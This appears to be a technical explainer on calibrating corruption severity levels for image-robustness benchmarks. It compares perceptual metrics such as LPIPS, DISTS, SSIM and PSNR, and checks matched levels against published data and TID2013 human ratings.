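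It is harder to say which of the two builders would be right. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that LPIPS was not sensitive enough to fog after looking at the pictures themselves. They collected no ratings and call the results not necessarily conclusive. The unit is also ambiguous, since a low equivalent noise can mean that LPIPS is not very sensitive to fog or that it is very sensitive to noise. Some evidence supports the second reading. The AlexNet version with weights fitted to human choices gave nearly every corruption type a lower equivalent noise than the version without them, so the fitting seems to have made LPIPS relatively more sensitive to noise.

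Whether a score is right also depends on what the scale should equalize. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that even the mildest fog is visible at a glance, while the objects in it remain recognizable. A low score for fog is therefore wrong if the scale measures perceived quality, but may be about right if it measures recognizability. LPIPS does respond to fog, with averages that rise from 0.155 at native level 1 to 0.690 at level 5 in measurements by Becker and colleagues.

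### What DISTS and DreamSim tolerate

DISTS, short for deep image structure and texture similarity, also uses VGG features. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity*, apply the two factors of the SSIM formula to each channel over the whole picture. The factor with the averages compares texture, and the one with the variances and covariance compares structure. DISTS is 1 minus a weighted sum of these terms. It doesn't rescale the features to length 1, so halving all of them lowers both terms to 0.8, ignoring the small constants. The same change leaves LPIPS at zero, so DISTS detects this kind of contrast loss and LPIPS does not.

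Ding and colleagues fitted the weights of DISTS to reproduce human ratings from KADID-10k and to give a distance near zero between two patches cut from the same texture. KADID-10k contains 81 photographs with 25 distortion types at five levels. DISTS therefore gives a small distance when one patch of grass replaces another, and it changes little under mild shifts and stretches. This makes it a candidate for scoring elastic warping, which VIF cannot score properly. Its agreement with KADID-10k ratings is not independent evidence, because its weights were fitted to those ratings.

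DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts more emphasis on content. In *JLD*, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026) explain that its training adjusts the network itself to fit human choices among triplets of images, while the usual version of LPIPS adjusts only the weights on top. In *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*, Wickrema, Leary and colleagues separated about 500 images into foreground and background and corrupted one or the other. Foreground damage lowered DreamSim's similarity score more than background damage did, while PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS responded mainly to the size of the damaged area. DreamSim's score also changed least when they cropped one to ten pixels from every edge.

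Two other comparisons suggest that DreamSim responds more to what a picture shows than to its exact details. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics place two crops of one real texture closer together than a real crop and a synthetic one. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS, even though DISTS was explicitly trained to tolerate texture differences. *Lost in Visual Translation* (Tiwari, Subrahmanyam and colleagues, 2026) used pictures that AI systems had reconstructed from brain recordings, and compared each metric with the similarity between automatic captions of the original and the reconstruction. The rank correlation was 0.11 for LPIPS, 0.23 for DISTS and 0.48 for DreamSim. Many of these reconstructions show the wrong object, which fog or noise never causes, so this second result is only weak evidence about corruptions.

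A severity scale that favors the foreground would give less weight to damage that falls mostly on the sky or a distant hillside, even if that damage makes the photograph look much worse. This weighting may suit a scale of recognizability better than one of perceived quality.

### Which scores keep rising with severity

Wickrema and colleagues wanted a metric for novel view synthesis, which renders a scene from a viewpoint no camera recorded. They applied 12 corruptions at 20 strengths to 24 pictures, mostly of buildings, and also used 750,000 images from ImageNet-C.

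The metrics differed most under blur. DreamSim's similarity fell gradually over the 20 strengths, while SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR dropped steeply after the first slight blur and then stayed almost level, so their scores for strong and very strong blur are hard to tell apart. Under rotation and warping, scores improved again past a certain strength as the picture turned back towards its original position. Changing the metric would not fix this, because beyond that point a higher strength no longer means more damage.

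On ImageNet-C, DreamSim again declined gradually for most corruption types, except fog and elastic warping. Its scores plateaued for fog, but the LPIPS averages from Becker and colleagues did not. SSIM and LPIPS followed the severity levels but separated the intermediate ones less clearly than DreamSim, and PSNR did worst.

Wickrema and colleagues say that DreamSim agrees with human judgment, but they support this with example pictures and collected no human ratings. A shallow curve is also less of a problem than it looks on their plots, which rescale every metric to a range from 0 to 1. An average over thousands of images can still separate two severity levels whose scores are close.

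LPIPS already has a user as a severity scale. Liao, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution*, needed severity scores to train a system that restores damaged pictures. They averaged LPIPS over a fixed set of photographs at many settings of four corruption types:

| Corruption type | Strongest setting | LPIPS there | Setting halfway up the LPIPS range | Share of the LPIPS range covered at the middle setting |
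|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | σ = 4 pixels | 0.658 | 1.3 | 72% |
| Downsampling | factor 7 | 0.597 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 40 on the 0 to 255 scale | 0.735 | 20 | 51% |
| JPEG compression | quality 30 | 0.130 | 59 | 46% |

The noise scores rise almost linearly, while the blur scores rise quickly at first and then more slowly. This fits the flattening Wickrema and colleagues saw, although Liao and colleagues' curve is still rising at σ = 4. JPEG compression covers a much smaller range than the others. Even its strongest setting here matches only very slight blur or very faint noise. To match stronger blur or noise, a benchmark builder would have to lower JPEG quality well below 30, as ImageNet-C does.

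Liao and colleagues preferred LPIPS to DISTS and three other learned metrics because its curves were the smoothest. The DISTS curve, for example, reversed slightly at the strongest downsampling. But they first rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 within each corruption type, so their comparison shows that LPIPS orders the settings of one type well, but not whether a score of 0.13 means the same for JPEG compression as for noise.

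Saini and colleagues compare corruption types directly, though only for a single photograph. They mixed blur and a colour change in varying proportions and traced the mixtures that had the same score. With VGG-based LPIPS, a pure colour change had to be 1.61 times as large as a pure blur to reach that score. The ratio was 1.64 with DISTS but only 1.06 with squared pixel error. The lower sensitivity of LPIPS and DISTS to colour change is plausible, since people see fine detail less sharply in colour than in brightness. Matching severity levels by LPIPS would therefore pair blur with larger colour errors than matching by PSNR would.

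Similarity in CLIP, a newer network that links images with text, follows blur and faded colour more closely than PSNR does, but noise less closely. Tiwari and colleagues measured how well scores follow four strengths of each degradation, pooling all pictures into one rank correlation. CLIP similarity reached 0.93 for blur, 0.89 for faded colour and 0.82 for noise, compared with 0.74, 0.63 and 0.97 for PSNR. They used only 64 pictures for CLIP and 1,085 for PSNR, so small differences mean little, but the reversal between blur and noise is large.

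### Choices to fix and report

An LPIPS score such as 0.3 is incomplete without the name of the network used to compute it. The AlexNet and VGG versions have different channels and weights, so their scores are on different scales. Researchers use both; *SILO* (2025), an image restoration paper, reports the AlexNet version in its main results and notes that earlier work mostly used VGG. Anyone matching corruption severities by LPIPS should choose one network first and use it for every corruption type.

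LPIPS scores also depend on the variant. Zhang and colleagues offer features without fitted weights, a "lin" variant with fitted weights on a fixed network, a "tune" variant that also retrains the network, and a "scratch" variant that trains it from random values. Retraining VGG raised agreement on ordinary distortions to 79.3%, but retraining generally lowered agreement on the outputs of real restoration software, so fitting more closely to one set of distortions can reduce accuracy on others. In the comparison with equivalent noise, even adding the lin weights changes how much noise matches a given level of fog. A report should name the variant and the software release.

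Image size can change how a metric compares with others. TID2013 is a collection of rated photographs with 24 distortion types. When Saini and colleagues enlarged its pictures from 256 to 512 pixels, the rank correlation between VGG-based LPIPS and the ratings fell from 0.757 to 0.661, and that of DISTS fell from 0.815 to 0.717. Ding and colleagues report 0.727 for SSIM on the same collection, so LPIPS looks better than SSIM at 256 pixels and worse at 512.

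A learned distance can score the same noise differently on different pictures, partly because its network learned to recognize objects at a certain size. *Towards a Semantic Perceptual Image Metric* (Chinen, Ballé and colleagues, 2018) tests a related distance, built from VGG features, by adding the same noise to a picture at several sizes. The distance reacted strongly to the noisy face only in the smallest version, where the face was about 90 pixels high. It also reacted much more strongly to noise on an intact face than to identical noise on the same face with its pixels scrambled. The average severity of a corruption can therefore depend on what the photographs show, and settings matched on portraits may not stay matched on landscapes.

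### Circularity

The greatest difficulty with network-based distances arises when the benchmark tests similar networks. Suppose that noise badly disrupts the features of ImageNet classifiers, while people still recognize the images fairly well. LPIPS takes its features from such a classifier, so the noise gets a high LPIPS score. The builder then weakens the noise until its score matches that of the other corruption types. The classifiers now make fewer errors under noise, and the benchmark partly hides the weakness it should have exposed. If a corruption barely changed the features, the builder would instead strengthen it until its score matched the others.

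In the extreme case, the metric uses the features of the network under test, so matched severity levels move those features by equal amounts by construction. VGG-based LPIPS and a ResNet-50 under test are less closely related, but both networks learned the same labels from the same photographs. ImageNet-C also divides a model's errors by AlexNet's, so someone who matches levels with AlexNet-based LPIPS and then computes the mean corruption error (mCE) relies on AlexNet twice.

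There is evidence that LPIPS tracks the performance of other networks. *A Copula-based Semantics-Structure Minimization Framework for QoS Guaranteed Wireless Communications* (2025) compared metrics with the accuracy of an object detector over 15 settings of JPEG compression, blur and noise. LPIPS predicted the loss of accuracy much better than PSNR did. This makes LPIPS useful for forecasting a detector's failures, but it also raises the concern that a severity scale based on LPIPS may be circular. The result does not prove circularity, because a metric that perfectly measured lost visual information would also predict detector failures.

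Zhang and colleagues give the best evidence that the agreement between learned distances and human judgements isn't only an artefact of ImageNet labels. Networks trained without object labels, to solve image puzzles or generate pictures, agreed with human choices about as well as classifiers did. PIM uses neither labels nor human ratings, but it is still a convolutional network and may share some weaknesses with the models under test.

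A benchmark builder can measure how much the choice of metric matters by matching the severity levels three times, once each with AlexNet-based LPIPS, PIM, and a formula such as VIF. If a classifier looks weaker against noise than against fog under all three, the finding doesn't depend on one network's features. If the order changes, the builder needs human judgments to decide between the metrics.

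## Measuring severity levels and adjusting them to match

How far apart the corruption types of a real benchmark lie is a matter of measurement. Becker and colleagues have done the most extensive measuring so far described here. They gathered 59 operators, each a piece of code that applies one type of damage, from three sources:

- 19 from ImageNet-C and its extensions
- 24 from research on image quality, derived from the distortions in KADID-10k
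- 16 that imitate camera and system failures, such as a damaged sensor or a faulty data link

They applied all five native levels of every operator to the same 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labeled objects. The resulting 295 settings produced almost 1.5 million damaged pictures, which they call COCO-Degradation. For each setting, they scored every picture against its original with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, then averaged each metric over the pictures.

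Four of the ImageNet-C types came out as follows, with LPIPS first and PSNR in decibels in brackets:

| Corruption type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 (22.3) | 0.419 (19.0) | 0.513 (15.8) | 0.595 (13.1) | 0.664 (10.6) |
| Defocus blur | 0.276 (24.6) | 0.340 (23.6) | 0.428 (22.2) | 0.489 (21.4) | 0.534 (20.7) |
| Fog | 0.206 (13.9) | 0.255 (12.9) | 0.311 (12.3) | 0.340 (12.2) | 0.404 (11.8) |
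| JPEG compression | 0.215 (28.1) | 0.258 (27.2) | 0.286 (26.7) | 0.354 (25.5) | 0.416 (24.4) |

On LPIPS, the strongest JPEG compression is about as severe as noise at level 2. The drop in quality per level also varies, at roughly 3 dB for noise and roughly 1 dB for JPEG. For fog, quality drops only 0.1 dB from level 3 to level 4, where the thickness setting stays the same.

The noise row can also be used to check the measurements. Its average PSNR is higher than the formula predicts before clipping, by 0.4 dB at level 1 and 2.2 dB at level 5. Clipping should produce a gap that grows with the noise in this way.

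Two different operators are called fog, one in ImageNet-C and one in the camera-failure set. The average LPIPS rises from 0.155 to 0.690 for the camera-failure version, but covers a much smaller range for ImageNet-C's.

### Levels that run out of order

For some types, a higher native level produces a milder score:

| Corruption type | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
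| Glass blur | 0.249 (23.5) | 0.309 (23.7) | 0.418 (20.9) | 0.441 (21.3) | 0.491 (20.8) |
| Saturation | 0.112 (22.9) | 0.187 (20.8) | 0.083 (22.9) | 0.256 (15.5) | 0.337 (12.7) |
| Elastic warping | 0.424 (14.4) | 0.511 (12.8) | 0.207 (18.7) | 0.332 (18.6) | 0.404 (18.2) |

The parameter lists in YAMLE's copy of the code account for most of this. Glass blur smooths the picture and then swaps nearby pixels. From level 1 to level 2, the smoothing gets stronger and the swaps reach further, but the number of swapping rounds drops from two to one. It drops again, from three to two, between levels 3 and 4. PSNR improves slightly at both steps while LPIPS worsens, so whether the levels are in order of severity depends on the metric.

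Saturation is a clearer case because its five levels mix two types of corruption, desaturation and oversaturation. Levels 1 and 2 multiply the colour saturation by 0.3 and 0.1, which turns the picture nearly grey. Level 3 doubles the saturation, and levels 4 and 5 increase it until the colours are garish. Anyone who wants a usable severity curve should separate the two types.

Elastic warping switches from broad bends to ripples at level 3. It also shifts and skews the whole picture, by up to 10% of its width at level 1, 20% at level 2 and only 2% from level 3 on. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the maximum falls from 45 pixels at level 2 to 4 at level 3. Level 5 is milder than level 1 on both metrics.

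Zoom blur and frost show smaller irregularities, in which a metric improves as the severity level rises. Zoom blur averages a picture with enlarged copies of itself, and its LPIPS scores from level 1 to level 5 are 0.395, 0.444, 0.431, 0.458 and 0.449. The score drops at levels 3 and 5, the only two levels where the code widens the spacing between enlargements, which may leave sharper ghost edges. Frost gains 0.6 dB of PSNR from level 3 to level 4, where the code keeps the frost layer at the same strength and darkens the photograph underneath. Frost had made the whole picture too bright, so the darkening brings the pixel values closer to the original.

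### Measured damage and detector errors

Becker and colleagues also ran object detectors on the corrupted images. They mainly used YOLOv10-m, which draws a box around each object and names it, and they repeated the tests with three other detectors to see whether the pattern held across designs. The ImageNet-C operators generally lowered the detector's accuracy more than the image-quality operators did at the same native level. The camera failures differed from both, and some made accuracy collapse abruptly.

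They attribute the first difference to design, since ImageNet-C was meant as a stress test, while quality researchers want steps that viewers can tell apart. The scores suggest that much of the difference comes from how strong the corruptions are. Both families include a Gaussian blur. In the quality family, level 1 leaves the picture unchanged and level 3 scores 27.4 dB and 0.161 on LPIPS, close to the 27.5 dB and 0.171 of ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur at its lowest level. Anyone who compares the two at level 3 is therefore comparing a mild blur with a strong one.

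Becker and colleagues call such scores descriptive rather than predictive. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS measure how much an image differs from its original, but a detector may still perform much worse on one corruption type than another at the same score. The paper's benchmark results all use native severity levels, which keeps them comparable with earlier benchmarks. Elastic warping adds a further complication because it moves the objects but not the marked boxes, so a detector can lose points for correctly locating an object that has moved.

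That caution seems right, since even a metric that agrees well with human ratings may not predict a detector's errors. But if the builder keeps the native levels, they remain unequal even though they have been measured.

### From measured levels to matched levels

Matching them takes five steps.

1. Choose a metric and a set of clean pictures.
2. Trace each type's severity curve by applying many settings to those pictures and averaging the scores.
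3. Check that each curve moves in one direction, and split or shorten it where it turns.
4. Pick target scores that all types can reach, and invert each curve to find the setting that produces each target.
5. Apply the chosen settings to other pictures and measure again.

Five native levels give a coarse curve. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* used 20 strengths per type, which is enough to show where a curve flattens. For types with a random element, such as noise or fog, reusing the same random draw at every strength helps. Otherwise, a small bump in the curve may come from a new fog pattern rather than thicker fog.

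Averaging over more pictures gives a more precise measure of severity. Suppose LPIPS scores at one setting vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1, an invented but reasonable figure. The standard error of the average is then 0.014 for 50 pictures and 0.0014 for 5,000. The usage example for imdeg, the software library that Becker and colleagues released, calibrates on 50 pictures, which is enough to tell mild corruption from severe but too few if neighbouring levels differ by 0.02. Using the same pictures for every corruption type cancels some of the error.

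**Inverting the curve.** Linear interpolation is the quickest way. If settings p₁ and p₂ score s₁ and s₂, and the target s lies between those scores, then

p = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) · (s − s₁) ÷ (s₂ − s₁)

For noise measured by PSNR, the interpolation error can be checked because the exact σ for a target PSNR is known. Before clipping, a target of 20 dB requires σ = 0.100. Interpolating between levels 1 and 2 gives σ = 0.102, which results in a PSNR of 19.8 dB. Interpolating between more closely spaced points reduces the error.

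Bisection works even when the metric does not change linearly with the corruption setting. The builder starts with one setting that is too mild and one that is too severe, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the target. Five rounds narrow the interval from 0.08–0.12 to a width of 0.00125. Each round requires another pass over the images, and the metric must only rise or only fall across the interval.

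Interpolating between severity levels can give the wrong setting for saturation. The saturation multiplier is 0.1 at level 2, with an LPIPS score of 0.187, and 2 at level 3, with a score of 0.083. For a target score of 0.135, halfway between the two, linear interpolation gives a multiplier of 1.05. But a multiplier of 1 leaves the image unchanged, so the actual score at 1.05 is close to zero.

The imdeg library uses a simpler method and picks the native level whose score is nearest to the target. This leaves the original code unchanged, but the match can be poor. For a target LPIPS of 0.375, the nearest level is 2 for both noise, at 0.419, and defocus blur, at 0.340. Both types therefore stay at level 2, and their scores still differ by 0.079.

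Matching on average uses a single setting for the whole collection, while matching per picture adjusts the setting until each picture reaches the target. The difference can be large. For example, at σ = 0.08, a flat patch has an SSIM of 0.12 and a patch of foliage has an SSIM of 0.93, so they average about 0.5 although neither is near it. Bringing each patch to exactly 0.5 would require σ = 0.03 for the flat patch and σ = 0.28 for the foliage.

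For a benchmark, matching the average is usually better than matching each picture separately. Per-picture matching can make noise nine times stronger in a picture of a tree, which doesn't happen with a real camera. It also makes the strength of the corruption depend on the content, so a classifier might appear weak on foliage only because foliage received the most noise.

Per-picture control makes more sense as a safety limit. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) describes a training method that generates damaged pictures automatically and can occasionally destroy one. The method measures each picture's SSIM against the clean original and searches for a weaker version if the score is too low. Only the extreme cases change, so most pictures keep their natural spread of scores. A benchmark builder could similarly use one setting for all pictures and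 weaken the corruption only for those that score below a limit.

Average PSNR depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the conversion to decibels. Two images at 10 and 30 dB average 20 dB, but averaging their squared errors first and then converting gives 13 dB. Either method is defensible, as long as the same one is used for every corruption type.

Sometimes no native level is severe enough. Becker and colleagues extend their scale beyond the strongest level in equal steps of the metric, and find that the extra targets often all map back to native level 5. They treat this as a sign that the operator's range is too short. One can then add stronger settings or apply the operator twice, for example at level 5 and again at a lower level. Becker and colleagues advise reporting such double applications separately, since the result is no longer the original corruption.

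### A worked example at LPIPS 0.40

Take a target LPIPS of 0.40 and interpolate in the table of four types. The settings below assume the parameter lists in YAMLE:

| Corruption type | Matched level | Approximate setting | PSNR there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.8 | σ = 0.11 | 19.7 dB |
| Defocus blur | 2.7 | radius 5.4 pixels | 22.7 dB |
| Fog | 4.9 | thickness 2.97 | 11.8 dB |
| JPEG compression | 4.7 | quality 8 | 24.7 dB |

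For noise, (0.400 − 0.329) ÷ (0.419 − 0.329) = 0.79, so the target lies 79% of the way from level 1 to level 2.

Some settings can't take the exact value. JPEG quality is a whole number, and interpolation gives 7.8, so the builder has to use 8 and accept a score of about 0.395. The defocus code builds its blur disk from whole pixels, so every radius from 5.10 to 5.38 produces the same disk. Fog has two parameters, thickness and texture, and the builder has to decide how to change them together. The obvious choice is to follow the straight line from level 4 to level 5, but another path would give a different fog with the same score.

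The four matched settings differ by almost 13 dB in PSNR. The squared error for fog is about 19 times that for JPEG compression. Fog reaches an LPIPS of 0.40 only near its strongest native level, which fits the metric's low sensitivity to fog that Bhardwaj and colleagues noticed.

Matching all four on PSNR isn't possible within the native levels, because fog runs from 11.8 to 13.9 dB and JPEG compression from 24.4 to 28.1 dB. Noise and fog do overlap on PSNR, but their relative severity depends on the metric. The mildest fog equals noise at level 3.7 on PSNR but is milder than the mildest noise on LPIPS.

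Even on LPIPS, the shared range is narrow, from 0.329 (the weakest noise) to 0.404 (the thickest fog). Five evenly spaced levels would be 0.019 apart, and all five noise settings would fall between native levels 1 and 1.8. Weaker noise and a smaller blur radius would extend the range downwards. Extending it upwards would require thicker fog and JPEG quality below 7, but JPEG quality can't drop much further because its minimum is 1.

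### Benchmarks that set their levels by SSIM

At least two published suites have had their severity levels matched this way. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built corruptions that follow the geometry of a scene, such as fog that thickens with distance and defocus blur that leaves one depth sharp. They wanted to compare these with the 2D versions in ImageNet-C, but found that the severity levels didn't correspond.

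They therefore adjusted each corruption type that has a counterpart, such as motion blur, until its average SSIM at every level equalled that of the counterpart. For types without a counterpart, they chose settings that gave a similar SSIM range. They computed the averages used for matching over 16,000 test pictures from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes. They did not match viewpoint changes or occlusions by other objects, because these alter the scene itself.

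This aligns two versions of the same corruption type but does not put different types on one scale. At level 3, the new fog has the same SSIM as the old fog, and the new motion blur has the same SSIM as the old motion blur, so any gap between fog and motion blur in ImageNet-C carries over. This is not a problem for the comparison Kar and colleagues had in mind, and SSIM is more reliable for comparing one blur with another than for comparing blur with noise.

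Two blurs with the same average SSIM can still damage different parts of an image. If the flat blur lowers SSIM to 0.7 everywhere and the depth-dependent blur leaves half of the image untouched, the other half must fall to 0.4 for the averages to match. An object in the sharp half is then easier to recognize than under the flat blur, and an object in the blurred half is harder to recognize. Settings matched on one image collection may also not match on another, since indoor scenes, for example, have no sky.

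*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss et al., 2025) aims for one severity scale across corruption types. The benchmark tests systems that estimate motion and depth from stereo video, using rendered film scenes with 20 types of corruption. It has only one severity level per type because testing a single model on all 20 produces 2.1 terabytes of raw output. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues tuned each type separately, aiming for an SSIM of about 0.7. The final values are between 0.70 and 0.75, except for the four kinds of noise, which are between 0.20 and 0.22.

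Oei and colleagues made an exception for noise because SSIM reacts more strongly to it than to blur, and noise at an SSIM of 0.7 would have looked too faint. In a flat patch, an SSIM of 0.7 corresponds to σ = 0.02, whereas they chose σ = 0.115. The decision seems sensible, but it means that they matched noise to the other corruptions by eye rather than by SSIM.

A user study tested the benchmark's severity settings. Participants saw a clean frame and three corrupted versions, at SSIM 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and picked the one that looked reasonably corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still close to the original. They picked the benchmark's setting in 87% of 140 choices across five corruption types. Because the options were so far apart, this result rules out only large errors. For noise, the benchmark's setting was also the strongest option, so it's unclear whether people would have accepted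 more. Participants also didn't compare noisy frames directly with blurred ones.

The matching has a consequence for how Oei and colleagues score models. Robustness in their sense is the change in a model's output divided by the change in its input:

‖f(I) − f(Iᶜ)‖ ÷ ‖I − Iᶜ‖

where I is the clean picture, Iᶜ the corrupted one and f the model. They drop the denominator on the grounds that equal SSIM has made all the input changes similar. But the denominator measures differences in pixel values, and SSIM does not equalize those. Before clipping, their brightness change moves every pixel by 0.39, while their Gaussian noise moves pixels by 0.115 on average (as a root mean square).

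This can reverse a result. SPyNet, one of the motion estimators, shifts its estimates by 2.72 pixels on average under the brightness change and by 2.22 under Gaussian noise, so brightness looks worse. Dividing by the input changes gives about 7 for brightness and 19 for noise, so noise looks worse. A builder who drops a denominator after matching should check that the matching metric measures the same thing as the denominator.

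Corruptions with equal SSIM can also differ greatly in difficulty, which is consistent with Becker and colleagues' caution. Defocus blur and JPEG compression both have an SSIM of 0.70, but the blur changes the estimates of SEA-RAFT, another motion estimator, by 0.20 pixels, while the compression changes them by 4.02. Rain at the same SSIM changes them by 16.73 pixels, though part of that change may be correct because falling drops add real motion to the scene.

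### Faults in the measured scores

A severity curve is only as good as the code that computes it, and the tables of Becker and colleagues contain several entries that a builder should not use without checking. The clearest involves the two Gaussian blurs at level 5:

| Source of the operator | PSNR | LPIPS | 1-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 20.8 dB | 0.544 | 0.032 |
| Image-quality family | 21.3 dB | 0.491 | 0.393 |

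The two blurs score similarly on two metrics, with ImageNet-C's slightly stronger. On 1-SSIM, however, the quality family's blur scores twelve times as high as ImageNet-C's. Matching the two families by SSIM would make the quality family's level 3, at 0.081, already appear more severe than the strongest blur in ImageNet-C.

The settings in RobustSpring help to decide which figure is out of line, because some of them nearly coincide with native levels of ImageNet-C:

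| Corruption type | Oei and colleagues | 1-SSIM | Becker and colleagues | 1-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.115 | 0.80 | σ = 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Defocus blur | radius 6 | 0.30 | radius 6 | 0.017 |
| Gaussian blur | σ = 4 | 0.30 | σ = 4 | 0.021 |
| JPEG compression | quality 6 | 0.30 | quality 7 | 0.021 |

Differences between the pictures can hardly explain 14- to 47-fold gaps. According to the SSIM formula, even a strongly textured patch of foliage should have a 1-SSIM of about 0.15 at σ = 0.12, and smooth areas should score far higher. An average of 0.017 over ordinary photographs is therefore too low for SSIM with its usual settings. This makes the ImageNet-C column of 1-SSIM scores the suspect one, though the cause can't be determined from the scores alone.

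Other operators appear to leave the picture unchanged. In the quality family, impulse noise, colour shift, quantization, colour blocks and displaced patches all score 50 dB at every level. Becker and colleagues note that such a score means either that the picture is unchanged or that the metric has reached its limit. For impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, 50 dB would mean that only about one pixel in 30,000 was altered, whereas the mildest version in ImageNet-C alters 3%. If the detectors received the same pictures, they would appear perfectly robust to these five types, and the quality family as a whole would look milder.

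Some scores are wrong in the opposite direction. The quality family's JPEG compression falls to 0.5 dB at level 5, while ImageNet-C's scores 24.4 dB. Compression can't do more damage than changing every pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from its original value, and even that would give 2.3 dB for a picture with evenly spread pixel values. The family's linear contrast change scores 0.9 dB at levels 1, 2 and 4 but more than 31 dB at levels 3 and 5, and its jitter scores practically the same at all five levels.

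An automatic matching routine would accept all of these numbers, because nearest-level matching always returns some level, even from a curve that is flat at 50 dB. Plotting the curves shows which ones are flat or jump, and comparing two metrics reveals cases like the Gaussian blur. Looking at one picture per corruption type, at its mildest and strongest settings, takes a few minutes and would catch an operator that leaves the picture unchanged.

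## Checking matched levels against human quality ratings

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.11 and JPEG compression at quality 8 both score about 0.40 on LPIPS, but the two images may not look equally degraded to people. Only human ratings can show whether they do. Public databases of rated images cover many of the same corruption types, so a benchmark builder can learn a good deal from them before recruiting raters.

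### How people rate damaged pictures

In the simplest procedure, people see one picture at a time and grade it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average grade is the picture's mean opinion score. *A comprehensive evaluation of full-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k* (Varga, 2019) also describes procedures in which people see the original alongside the picture, or choose the better of two damaged pictures.

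TID2013 uses the last kind. In *Image database TID2013*, Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues (2015) applied 24 distortion types at five levels to 25 pictures. A viewer saw an original with two damaged versions and chose the one that differed less from it. The chosen version got a point. Each of an original's 120 versions was compared nine times per viewer, mostly with versions that had similar totals, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. More than 30 people judged the versions of each original, and a version's rating is its average number of points across viewers, from 0 to 9.

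The rating procedure seems to have little effect on the order of the pictures. *TID2008*, by Ponomarenko, Lukin and colleagues, describes the smaller predecessor, which has 17 distortion types and four levels. It also reports a test in which 60 people graded the versions of one photograph from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between these grades and the ratings from the other procedure was 0.97, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

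Each viewer in the tournament divides 540 points among the 120 versions of an original, so the ratings for every original average 4.5, even if damage generally looks worse on a portrait than on a forest. Ratings of noise and blur are therefore comparable within one photograph but less so across different photographs. Mikhailiuk, Pérez Ortiz and Mantiuk later rescaled the ratings to reduce this problem and released them as *Cross-content quality scaling of TID2013 image quality dataset*.

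### Perfect within each type, weak when pooled

A metric can rank the damage perfectly within every corruption type and still be useless for matching the types. These invented scores and ratings show how:

| Level | Blur: SSIM | Blur: rating | Noise: SSIM | Noise: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 4.3 | 0.75 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.3 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.35 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.15 | 3.1 |

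Within each type, a lower score always goes with a lower rating, so the rank correlation is 1 for both blur and noise. Across all eight pictures, it is 0.36. When the types are matched at an SSIM of 0.60, the blurred picture is rated 1.3 and the noisy one, by interpolation, about 4.2.

The metric in this example responds to increases in both blur and noise, but it scores the wrong amounts of each as equally severe. It would still pass the smoothness test that Liao and colleagues used to choose LPIPS.

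### Ratings at equal PSNR

TID2008 and TID2013 test PSNR directly, because Ponomarenko and colleagues set the distortion levels by PSNR. In TID2008, the targets for almost all distortion types were about 30, 27, 24 and 21 dB, and TID2013 added a milder level at about 33 dB. They adjusted the settings for each picture separately until the PSNR was within 0.025 dB of the target for some types and 0.2 dB for the most difficult ones. To reach 21 or 24 dB by changing the colour saturation, they sometimes had to go beyond grey and invert the colours.

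The preview of Hugging Face's *TID2013 Image Quality Assessment Dataset* lists the ratings for the first photograph without naming the distortion types. Two patterns confirm that the ratings are in order of type number. The ratings for contrast alternate between decreases and increases, and those for coloured blocks improve as the blocks become fewer.

| Distortion type | 33 dB | 30 dB | 27 dB | 24 dB | 21 dB |
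|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.51 | 5.57 | 4.94 | 4.38 | 3.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.19 | 4.47 | 3.49 | 3.00 | 2.11 |
| JPEG compression | 5.97 | 5.95 | 4.92 | 3.22 | 2.08 |
| JPEG2000 compression | 5.91 | 5.68 | 4.69 | 3.68 | 1.46 |
| Contrast change | 5.35 | 6.62 | 4.08 | 6.24 | 2.97 |
| Coloured blocks | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.11 | 3.58 | 3.89 |

At 21 dB, the ratings of the first 20 types range from 1.46 for JPEG2000 to 4.71 for a kind of noise that texture partly hides. This spread of 3.3 points is twice the drop in rating for Gaussian noise from 33 to 21 dB. It is too large to be sampling error, since the standard error of a rating is about 0.14. The contrast increase at 24 dB is even rated better than Gaussian noise at 33 dB, although its squared error is about eight times as large.

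One can also use the table to match corruptions by rating. A rating of 4.4 corresponds to Gaussian noise at about 24 dB, JPEG compression at 26 dB and blur at 30 dB. For this photograph, noise must have almost four times the squared error of blur to look equally bad.

These ratings are for a single photograph, but another in the database shows a similar gap. Saini and colleagues report a rating of 1.66 for JPEG compression at 21.6 dB and 4.47 for colour noise at 21.3 dB. Across all TID2013 pairs matched on PSNR, they found that PSNR predicted which version people preferred 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance, as expected when only tiny differences in PSNR remain. Their own metric, JLD, predicted the preferred version in 79.9% of the same pairs, so viewers had real preferences that PSNR did not capture. JLD compares features inside a vision network and gives more weight to those that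 most affect the network's output.

### Correlations on TID2013 and KADID-10k

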